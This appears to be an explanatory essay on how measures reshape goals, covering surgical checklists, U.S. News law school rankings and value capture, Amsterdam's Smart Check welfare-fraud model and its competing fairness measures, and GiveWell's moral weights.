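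The eight-hospital study supports part of this reply. Before the checklist, staff gave antibiotics properly to only 56 per cent of the patients who needed them, and afterwards to 83 per cent. Their expertise had not prevented routine omissions. But the researchers did not measure whether the checklist left staff with more attention for difficult problems.

ECRI summarises a checklist programme whose researchers counted "good catches", or problems that the checklist revealed. Experienced teams made a good catch on 16 per cent of the checklists they completed before the first cut, and about a third of the catches involved process faults. Closer adherence to the list did not predict more catches. This fits the idea that the conversation matters more than completing every item, but it could also mean that the scores did not measure adherence well.

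The same researchers suggested that good catches might be a better measure of a checklist than harm to patients, since serious harm is rare. A hospital would have to interpret the number of catches carefully, because a low count may mean that a team prepares well and has little to catch, or that it has stopped looking.

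## Law school rankings and what schools and students come to want

People can start to want a better figure for its own sake, unlike hospital staff who tick boxes to improve their figures but still want their patients to recover. C. Thi Nguyen's main example of this is the ranking of American law schools in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. Sociologists have studied the ranking by asking deans, staff and applicants how it changed what they do.

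### From a good law school to a rank

Someone who wants to attend a good law school may want a cheap one near her family, one that trains defence lawyers well, or one whose graduates join large firms. U.S. News gives every applicant the same ranking, which shows the order of the schools but not how far apart they are.

The magazine began with a poll in 1987. It asked 183 deans for their top ten schools, received 96 replies and published the twenty schools named most often (Sauder and Espeland, *Fear of Falling*, 2007). Since 1990 it has published a ranking every year, using a formula that combines opinion surveys with figures on each school's performance.

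In 2022 the deans of Yale and Harvard stopped sending U.S. News some of the data it asked for, and more than 60 schools joined the boycott. The magazine then changed its method so it no longer needed their cooperation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026). The table compares the weights in U.S. News' *Methodology* (2015) with the current ones in Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026).

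| Part of the score | 2015 | 2026 | Inputs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | 25% | Ratings by legal academics (12.5) and by lawyers and judges (12.5) |
| Jobs and bar exams | 20% | 58% | Employment ten months after graduation (33), passing the bar exam first time (18), passing it eventually (7) |
| Selectivity | 25% | 10% | Admission test scores (5), undergraduate grades (4), acceptance rate (1) |
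| Resources | 15% | 7% | Students per teacher (5), library (2) |

No ranking input in 2026 covers tuition fees, debt or the quality of teaching. For many applicants, the cost of attending is a large omission.

Before applying the weights, U.S. News puts the inputs on a common scale. It measures how far each school is from the average in standard deviations, a unit based on how much schools differ:

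contribution = weight × (school's figure − average) / standard deviation

Suppose, using invented figures, that the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for employment and 6 points for the median score on the LSAT, the main admission test. One more percentage point of employment then adds 33 / 10 = 3.3 to a school's total, and one more LSAT point adds 5 / 6, or about 0.83. In a graduating class of 200, a percentage point is two people, so finding a good job for one more graduate adds about as much to the total as raising the median LSAT score by two points.

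U.S. News published the weights of 33 and 5, but the trade-off of two LSAT points per graduate is hidden, like the library's trade-off between loans and opening hours. The law school rate depends on how much schools differ, so it can change every year. If schools became more alike in employment and the standard deviation fell to 5 points, the same graduate would be worth four LSAT points.

U.S. News sorts graduates' jobs into 45 types but does not reveal how much each type counts, according to TaxProf Blog, a site run by law professors. It does disclose that long-term, full-time jobs that require a law licence or make use of one get the most credit. TaxProf Blog (2026) reports that a full-time, long-term fellowship paid for by the school also gets full credit if the work requires a licence or a law degree. Such a fellowship may let a graduate do legal-aid work that no employer would fund,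 but it also lets a rich school raise its employment rate by paying its own graduates.

Small differences decide the order at the top. In April 2026 Stanford took first place alone after tying with Yale for three years. Of Stanford's 199 graduates in 2024, 98.4 per cent had long-term, full-time jobs or were in further study, compared with 96.2 per cent of Yale's 215. Yale would have closed that gap if five more of its graduates had been in such jobs or further study.

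### What the ranking did to the schools

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder began studying the ranking in 2001. They did 140 long interviews with administrators, teachers and staff, visited seven schools, and talked more briefly with 93 prospective students and 17 people who worked in admissions. They also analysed admissions data and found that a school's rank significantly affected how many applications it received, how many of them came from the strongest applicants, and how many of those admitted enrolled.

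*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) explains how differences in law school rankings can reinforce themselves. Suppose two schools are equally good, but one ranks slightly higher because of noise in the data. More applicants with high test scores choose it, its median score rises, and the following year it really is ahead on one of the measures used to calculate the rankings.

Administrators consistently said that schools spent more on marketing to raise their reputation scores, and more on merit scholarships for applicants who would improve the statistics of the incoming class. Administrators made these changes even when they doubted that the money was well spent. Jobs changed too, especially in admissions and careers offices, where staff now had to manage the numbers used in the rankings.

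Espeland and Sauder's 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, draws on more than 200 interviews. At that time the LSAT counted for 12.5 per cent of a school's ranking score, and schools routinely put it above everything else in an application, according to Higher Ed Dive. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) reports that admissions officials told the sociologists they knew this reduced the number of Black and Latino students, whose average LSAT scores are lower, partly because schools gave large scholarships for high scores without regard to need. The interviews are good evidence that officials believed this, but not of how many applicants lost a place or a grant.

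The ranking also put pressure on schools with unusual missions, such as training students for social activism or serving a local community that other schools neglected. The formula gave no credit for this work, so a school that kept to its mission dropped in the ranking, then lost donations and applicants. According to the summary of the book in *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024), most schools have since abandoned their original missions and now aim to rise in the ranking.

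The ranking affected schools differently depending on their position, local competitors and mission, and on whether they were close to the border between two tiers. A minority of administrators thought it had made schools perform better and given outsiders useful information.

### Gaming the number and coming to care about it

Many of the deans in these interviews hated the ranking, and one compared it to a cockroach infestation. In Farrell's interview, *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News*, Espeland and Sauder explained that deans still give it so much attention because students, employers and trustees act on it, and because deans have lost their jobs over poor results.

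A dean can game the rankings without believing that they measure what makes a law school good. She may move money into LSAT scholarships, or create fellowships that end just after the employment count, but she would stop if the rankings disappeared. This is an example of Goodhart's law and, where the fellowships involve no real work, of empty compliance.

Someone who has come to care about a ranking would miss it if it disappeared. David Lat, who wrote the Bloomberg column, recalls that some 30 years ago he looked up the ranking and, with little thought, picked the highest-ranked school that admitted him, which was Yale. Nguyen thinks deans mostly respond to bad incentives, but that the ranking changed what students valued. He reads Espeland and Sauder as showing that a majority of students cared directly about rank.

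The evidence that students come to want rank for its own sake is weaker than the evidence that they follow the ranking. Judges and law firm partners look at where a lawyer studied, so a student who cares only about her career has good reason to choose the higher-ranked school. Application figures look the same whether she wants the rank or the job. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking students to choose between schools with the same costs and career prospects but different ranks. Espeland and Sauder relied on what students said in interviews and online discussions, which is relevant but less decisive.

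A school can both game a ranking and come to care about it. A dean who begins by gaming the formula has to hire people, set them targets and praise them when the rank goes up. Ten years later, nobody on the staff may remember another way of judging the school. Espeland (2016) treats the two processes separately in *Reverse engineering and emotional attachments as mechanisms mediating the effects of quantification*. Reverse engineering means working out how the formula produces a rank in order to change that rank. A school can do this without caring about the ranking, but may become attached to it over the years.

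### What has changed since the boycott

The new weights made ranks less stable, at least at first. Tobin (2024), a law professor at Maryland, complained in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings* that at least two schools had risen 28 places in a year and one had fallen 37, although their teaching had probably changed little.

Overall ranks also moved away from legal academics' ratings of the schools. Academics rate Berkeley 4.5 out of 5, which ties it with Columbia and New York University for fifth place, but it is 16th overall. Harvard ties for second in reputation but is sixth overall, according to TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026). Academics may be slow to notice change, so the gap does not show that the formula got worse.

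Law schools' attitudes to the rankings are mixed. In a survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, listed by TaxProf Blog, 62 per cent of admissions officers said the rankings had lost prestige. Yet when U.S. News sent almost 200 schools their figures in 2026, 157 confirmed or corrected them, according to FindLaw.

The lower weight for the LSAT should have given schools less reason to offer merit scholarships. But students with high scores may also be more likely to pass the bar exam, which now counts for a quarter of the total, so schools may want them as much as before. Ranks and opinion surveys don't show whether they do, so someone would have to compare who received scholarships before and after 2022.

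### How a measure takes over

Nguyen defines value capture by what happens to a person or group, not by whether anyone forced it on them. His argument, including his explanation of why it happens and why it does harm, has five steps:

1. People's values are rich and subtle, or still forming.
2. An institution offers them a simplified version of those values, usually a number.
3. The simplified version is clear, other people share it, and following it is rewarding.
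4. It comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of their lives, in exactly the form in which they found it.
5. They stop fitting their values to their own lives, and their lives go worse as a result.

For the last step, Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. Nguyen used to climb rocks to advance up the official scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them gracefully, and came home happy. A person captured by a measure does not make this adjustment, because the measure is fixed and she has no say in how it works.

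Nguyen compares value capture to outsourcing, which saves effort but delivers a standard product. People often choose value capture freely, as when they buy a step counter to make themselves walk, and he doesn't claim that it is always wrong or that the harm lies in a loss of autonomy.

### Were students' values richer before?

In Nguyen's account, students used to choose a law school by reading about its mission, visiting it and talking to people, and the variety of schools made them think about what they wanted from a career. It is hard to know how common this was, because Espeland and Sauder began their interviews more than a decade after the annual rankings started, and the applicants they met had all chosen schools with rankings available. Nguyen also says there were no law school rankings before U.S. News, but Sauder and Espeland mention 1970s lists of the top nine schools.

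A ready-made value can also be better than the one it replaces. An applicant who wants to go wherever her uncle went may learn from the ranking that bar exam pass rates differ greatly between schools. Nguyen allows that she has not been captured if she takes this idea as a starting point and adapts it. But he compares borrowed values with well-fitted ones, and some people would otherwise have a poor value of their own.

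Nguyen concedes more on this point in his book *The Score* (2026) than he did in the paper. In an excerpt, *What's Lost When We Trade Play For Metrics And Optimization*, he writes that he could not have found the joy of moving well without the climbing grades he later gave up, because trying harder climbs forced him to pay attention to his body.

Climbers can try a different goal every weekend, though, whereas most lawyers choose a law school once, before they have any experience of legal work. Millgram's method needs repeated trials, so it supports Nguyen's argument better for hobbies and for managing a career than for choosing a law school, which is Nguyen's main example. An applicant has to rely partly on other people's judgment, whether it comes from a magazine or a lawyer she knows.

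### Why measures that travel lose context

Nguyen thinks a better formula would not solve the problem, because the features that make a measure useful to a large institution also make it a bad personal value. He bases this on *Trust in Numbers* (1995) by the historian Theodore Porter. A description in words can include a lot of detail, but readers need background knowledge to understand it. Somebody has to remove whatever depends on that knowledge before distant strangers can use the information and add it up.

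In Old English land measurement, a hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide would treat them more equally than one who gave each ten acres. But only local people could say how large a particular hide should be, while any official could measure an acre. Similarly, written comments on schoolwork can address whatever a particular student needs to improve, but an admissions office cannot sort thousands of them in a spreadsheet the way it can sort grades.

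The sociologists Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the word commensuration for turning different qualities into amounts of a common measure. One law school may have a clinic that defends tenants and another a seminar on company tax, and a student might reasonably want either. Once the clinic and the seminar matter only through their effect on each school's score, the schools differ only in amount, and one of them has to be better. Commensuration makes it possible to compare many cases, but harder to say that two schools are good in different ways.

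How much is lost depends on what is being measured. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, in its account of the book, explains that everyone counts deaths in the same way but there is no such agreement on how to count mental health. A sense of belonging, like mental health, is harder to count consistently than bar exam passes.

Much of the loss in the ranking also comes from combining the figures into a single score rather than from collecting them. A student cannot change U.S. News's formula, as Nguyen says, but one who wants to be a public defender can ignore the rank and start from the detailed job figures that schools must report to the American Bar Association every year.

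### Numbers as an answer to distrust

Porter also explains that officials turn to numbers, despite the loss, when others do not trust their judgment. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours. It developed strict methods of cost-benefit analysis largely because powerful opponents attacked its projects, and its engineers could defend a fixed method more easily than an expert opinion.

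Before the ranking appeared, a law school dean could assure applicants and trustees that the school was excellent, and few of them could check. Sauder and Espeland found that the ranking gave these groups a new way to question decisions. It reduced the authority of the dean's expertise, but it also gave outsiders some information.

Nguyen's picture of the time before rankings is open to a serious objection, because visits cost money and not every applicant knows a lawyer to talk to. If the ranking disappeared, an applicant whose parents never went to university might have nothing to replace it with, though one with a judge in the family might lose little. Espeland and Sauder themselves say that the ranking was particularly valuable when more people were going to college and looking beyond their own region.

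Outsiders would learn more from a short table of fees, bar results and jobs than from one number, though they would have to decide how much each column matters. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame, defends the ranking as a rough guide to groups of schools. He says these groups generally match both common opinion and employment, though they match employment partly because it makes up a third of the score. If the groups are the useful part, U.S. News could publish them without exact ranks.

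### Using a number without adopting it

Nguyen gives several reasons why people adopt a number as their own goal. People tend to believe what they can process easily, as psychologists have shown with familiar statements and legible fonts. He suggests that the same is true of numbers, but this is his own conjecture. Numbers also provide relief. Someone who has to weigh her career against her family and conscience may welcome a goal as clear as one in a game, and when everyone shares that goal, she no longer has to explain herself.

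These reasons would apply even where a number brings no money or power. In an example Nguyen takes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on how crude the ranking was. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, although no reward depended on it. A good place in the index may still have helped a government at home, so governments may have had some practical reason to care about it.

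People can still use a number without adopting it, and Nguyen's definition excludes them. A future immigration lawyer may look for a highly ranked school because she will need influence, but turn down the highest-ranked one for a school that teaches the work she wants to do. She checks the number against her own aims and can ignore it when it doesn't serve them. Some applicants seem to behave like this. Muller says more students now focus on cost and employment, which they could not do if rank dominated their reasoning.

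The harder cases involve people who believe they are only using the number. Nguyen calls this application capture. An academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth but judge each of his papers by the prestige of the journal that took it. Similarly, a law school could keep "service to the community" in its brochure but give its scholarships to the applicants with the best test scores. Asking people about their values will not reveal this, so a researcher has to look at what they do when the value and the number conflict.

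Nguyen says many people have told him that they started wearing a step counter for their health and realized years later that they had forgotten about health. Neither he nor the law school studies estimate how many people who start using a number as a tool end up letting it replace their original aim.

### Remedies

In the 2024 paper, Nguyen recommends what he calls value federalism. Just as a federal country has both national and local laws, values could have different scales, with shared targets for problems such as climate change and personal ones for exercise or family life. He does not think democratic participation alone would be enough. When he and his colleagues campaigned for the humanities at his university, they wanted creative new staff, but they dropped creativity and settled on targets for numbers and diversity because a changing group of representatives could keep track of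 those. He calls this value swamping, and it happened even though the members set the targets themselves.

In *The Score*, Nguyen advises people to treat institutional measures as lightly as they can, more like the simple scores in games, which players can quit whenever they like. He admits that this is harder at work, where someone who ignores her targets may lose her job, but she can at least keep in mind what she wanted the target for. People with power over a measure can do more. Nguyen lets students in his technology ethics class design the grading system together, and he reports that it went extremely well, mainly because they had to argue about what education is for.

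The only evidence for his remedies in these accounts is that class, as described by the teacher who ran it. Nobody compared it with an ordinary class or checked whether the students cared less about grades afterwards. Value federalism is a proposal about how to think, and Nguyen cites no trial of it.

Somewhat better evidence supports remedies that change the measures people face. Business schools have several competing rankings, and Sauder and Espeland interviewed 30 of their administrators for comparison with law schools. Business school deans said that small changes in any one ranking mattered less, that they had more control over their school's reputation, and that outsiders were a little more sceptical. But these schools still moved money and gamed the numbers.

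According to the Russell Sage Foundation, which published their book, Espeland and Sauder also suggested that schools might jointly refuse to send data to U.S. News, as dental schools had done. Law schools tried this six years later. The boycott helped change the ranking's weights but did not end the ranking, because U.S. News could get enough data from public sources to continue it.

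## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair test for welfare fraud

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began building Smart Check, a computer model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Unlike U.S. News, the city consulted the people it meant to score, and it tried the model on real applications before deciding whether to adopt it. The city stopped the project in November 2023.

The story is unusually well documented because the city shared its code and test results with Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which published a joint investigation in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center reprinted the main article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the analysis behind it is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing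 individual records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and gave the reporters the totals. Few governments have let outsiders look this closely, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that independent evaluations of such systems in use are still rare.

### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. Her money may also arrive late. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, told reporters that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

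The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection. According to internal documents, the city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and to save €2.4 million.

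Amsterdam's officials had reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2020 a court in The Hague had ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court found that the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy.

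Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

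The model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

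### What the model learned to predict

The team trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which is not the same as fraudulent. An investigation can end in a rejection, a lower payment or a request to correct the paperwork, and someone who filled in a form badly may not have intended to cheat. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

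The label was therefore a proxy for unlawful claims, and it depended on the judgment of earlier staff. If they had been too quick to find fault with migrants, the model would learn to do the same. The data also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

The best-measured example of this kind of substitution comes from American hospitals in 2013–2015. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that selected patients with complex health needs for extra care. The model predicted patients' medical costs instead of their needs. Costs seemed a reasonable proxy because sick people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally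 sick White patients.

On average, Black patients in the study cost 12 per cent more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) but had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

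Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the substitution because they had diagnoses and blood tests to compare with the costs. Amsterdam had no independent record of who had made an unlawful claim. If an investigator wrongly found fault with a migrant's application, the city's fairness tests would count the model's flag as correct.

### Four measures of fairness

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but there are several ways to measure that. Lighthouse Reports compares four of them, using figures for the first version of the model.

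| Measure | What it compares between groups | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants the model flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants not needing investigation whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

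The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly.

Measures can disagree like this when groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group really needs investigating. The table's figures imply base rates of about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others, if the labels are right. Suppose, for example, that in each group a model finds 80 per cent of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

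| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need investigating | 100 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 90 / 170 = 53% | 80 / 240 = 33% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable in group A. To make flags equally reliable while still finding the same 80 cases in group A, the model could wrongly flag only 40 people there. Applicants with nothing to investigate would then face a 4.4 per cent risk of a wrong flag in group A, and still 10 per cent in group B.

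The reason is a formula that links the measures. With p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and c for the share of true cases the model catches:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × c

If p differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities generally has to differ too. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related one for risk scores the same year. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or the model makes no mistakes.

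A poor model can become fairer on several measures at once, although it cannot become perfectly fair on all of them. If the model in the example had begun by wrongly flagging 180 people in group A, cutting that number to 90 would narrow the gap in both error rates and reliability. So the formula does not imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

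Amsterdam chose the false positive share because officials wanted each group to bear the same share of the harm done by unnecessary investigations. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions and captured too little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

This was a reasonable choice, but it made the model's bias look smaller. The false positive share divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people who did need investigating. On that measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 29 per cent more often than Dutch applicants. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it wrongly flagged the non-Dutch 70 per cent more often.

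### Correcting the model

In May 2022 the team ran the first model on about eleven months of past applications. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be flagged wrongly as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

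To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. Counting each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each labelled Western case as 1.25 gives both groups the equivalent of about 50. The team would also give more weight to non-Western cases not labelled this way, and less to the corresponding Western cases. Inputs that mainly indicate where someone comes from then become less useful for predicting the label.

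This worked on the past applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked.

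Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that treating migrants fairly on average would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. A team can test these narrower groups, but the fewer people a group contains, the harder it is to tell bias from chance.

### The pilot

The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city wanted to know whether the model was free of bias and whether it selected applications better than caseworkers did.

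According to the reporters, the model sent more people for investigation, although the city had built it to send fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. Caseworkers had treated these same groups worse, while the first model had treated men and non-Dutch applicants worse.

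Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess flags came from a threshold that was too low. More than half the people in the model's training data needed investigating, so the model greatly overestimated how many applicants did. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have worked for the earlier applicants but gone too far for the new ones, though nobody has shown this.

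The City of Amsterdam, by contrast, says that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It gives no figures, so the reporters' findings are better documented. Any comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because the sources disagree about what happened in the pilot. The reprinted MIT Technology Review article says a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city nothing to compare it with.

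"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the gap between men and women. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, a difference that could easily be chance. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the numbers would be 240 and about 293, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

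### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project instead, and the city council later agreed. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

When the city stopped the project, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks the city avoided this problem by acting as if returning to the old process were not a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold a model to a higher standard than its human predecessors. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation appeared.

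On the available evidence, their complaint is justified. The city demanded certainty that the model did not discriminate, a standard its caseworkers could not have met either. There is still some reason to be stricter with a model, because it applies the same mistake to every applicant, whereas caseworkers differ and a colleague may notice one's mistake. But this is also an argument for correcting the caseworkers, which the city had not systematically tried to do.

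### The clients' council

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, and explained the data, the inputs and the analysis of bias. In March 2022, before the first test of the model, the council asked the city to stop. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled that "everyone was against it".

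The council objected to parts of the model's design. It thought that treating someone's year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and the team removed age and reduced the number of inputs. The council also objected to the project itself. It said that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The team took more care to show that it used the data responsibly, but it went ahead with the project.

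De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. A small committee with several campaigners on it may also have been more hostile than most recipients. No survey of Amsterdam's recipients shows whether it was, but researchers have studied a similar question elsewhere.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first study, Americans chose between a public servant and an AI program that decided claims one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more of them. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Welfare claimants favoured the program less than other people did,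 by an average of 5.9 points.

Dong and colleagues also asked some people to answer as they thought the other group would. Americans who did not claim benefits overestimated claimants' support for the program by 6.4 points. In Britain, the researchers paid participants for accurate guesses, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' support by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Non-claimants did no better if they had claimed other benefits in the past or knew someone who was claiming. Telling people that a rejected claimant could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their preferences.

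A third study suggests one reason for the difference. When participants chose between two AI programs, claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, but both groups gave similar weight to wrongful rejections. A city could therefore misjudge claimants by assuming they mainly want a quick answer.

These results support asking recipients directly instead of relying on officials to imagine their views. They are weaker evidence that most recipients would have agreed with the Participation Council. The differences were small, and the programs in the surveys decided claims, whereas Smart Check only chose which ones to investigate.

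### An objection outside the tests

The four fairness measures could not have captured the council's main objection, because they compare groups with each other and the council objected to what the city would do to all of them. The false positive share would be equal across groups whether the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of each group or 50 per cent.

Another kind of measure could capture part of the objection. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent and the city has to investigate 100 people to find them all. It could report that it investigated 70 people who had committed no fraud and processed the data of the 900 people it didn't investigate. From these figures, the council could see how much the city intruded on people for each case of fraud it found. Somebody would still have to decide whether that was too much, and a person who thinks the city should not profile welfare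 applicants at all will not accept any number.

The court that ruled on SyRI did consider this kind of question when it weighed the public interest in finding fraud against the right to privacy. It could find a system unacceptable without showing that it treated one group worse than another. Amsterdam's human rights assessment gave the city a chance to do something similar. Elected politicians could also have debated the question, but city council members heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, said that questions such as when profiling is justified are "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

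The history also supports a more favourable view of the city's method. Officials decided in advance what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of applications and stopped when it fell short. The pilot showed that the model's bias had reversed, which tests on past applications had not revealed. Many governments have learned about such faults only after years of use, from the people they had wrongly accused.

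But the pilot protected applicants only against the failures the city had decided to look for. If the model had passed, the council's objection would have been just as strong, but no test result would have given the city a reason to stop. The safeguard also depended on the alderman, because the project's staff wanted to continue. The city could probably have learned most of this at less risk to applicants by having staff recheck the flagged applications without consequences, as they had in 2022.

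De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Amsterdam has since taken a small step in that direction. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the city has used the tool since July 2025 to select qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, and an official makes the final decision. The tool covers only people who have applied, but those it selects can expect a lower tax bill instead of an investigation.

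## GiveWell's charity estimates and the judgment that follows them

GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities where a donation does the most good. Its researchers estimate the good each programme does per dollar as a single number, using published weights that compare saving a child's life with raising a poor person's income. They also consider other factors when deciding what to fund. GiveWell made 131 grants worth $418 million between February 2025 and January 2026, according to its blog post (GiveWell, 2026), and it expects its grants for 2026 to exceed $1 billion.

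### One unit for lives, health and income

The spreadsheets count three main outcomes: deaths averted, years of ill health averted, and higher consumption, meaning that people can afford more of what they need. One unit of value is the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. A moral weight is the number of units that another outcome earns. GiveWell (2025) lists these, among others:

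| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting the loss of one healthy year to disability | 2.3 |
| Averting a lifetime of clubfoot | 30 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a child aged one to four | 127 |
| Averting the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
| Averting the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
| Averting the death of someone over 80 | 12 |

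For disability, researchers multiply the number of people by the condition's severity and by how long it would have lasted, much as Oregon did with quality-adjusted life years. Treating 100 children for clubfoot, with a severity of 0.237 and a benefit lasting 50 years, is worth 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units.

GiveWell values a rise in consumption in proportion to what a person already consumes. In a malaria spreadsheet, it assigns 1.44 units to each natural-log unit of consumption, or one unit per doubling. An extra $500 is therefore worth one unit to someone living on $500 a year, but only 0.14 to someone living on $5,000. The formula keeps the idea that money matters more to the poorest, which most donors would insist on.

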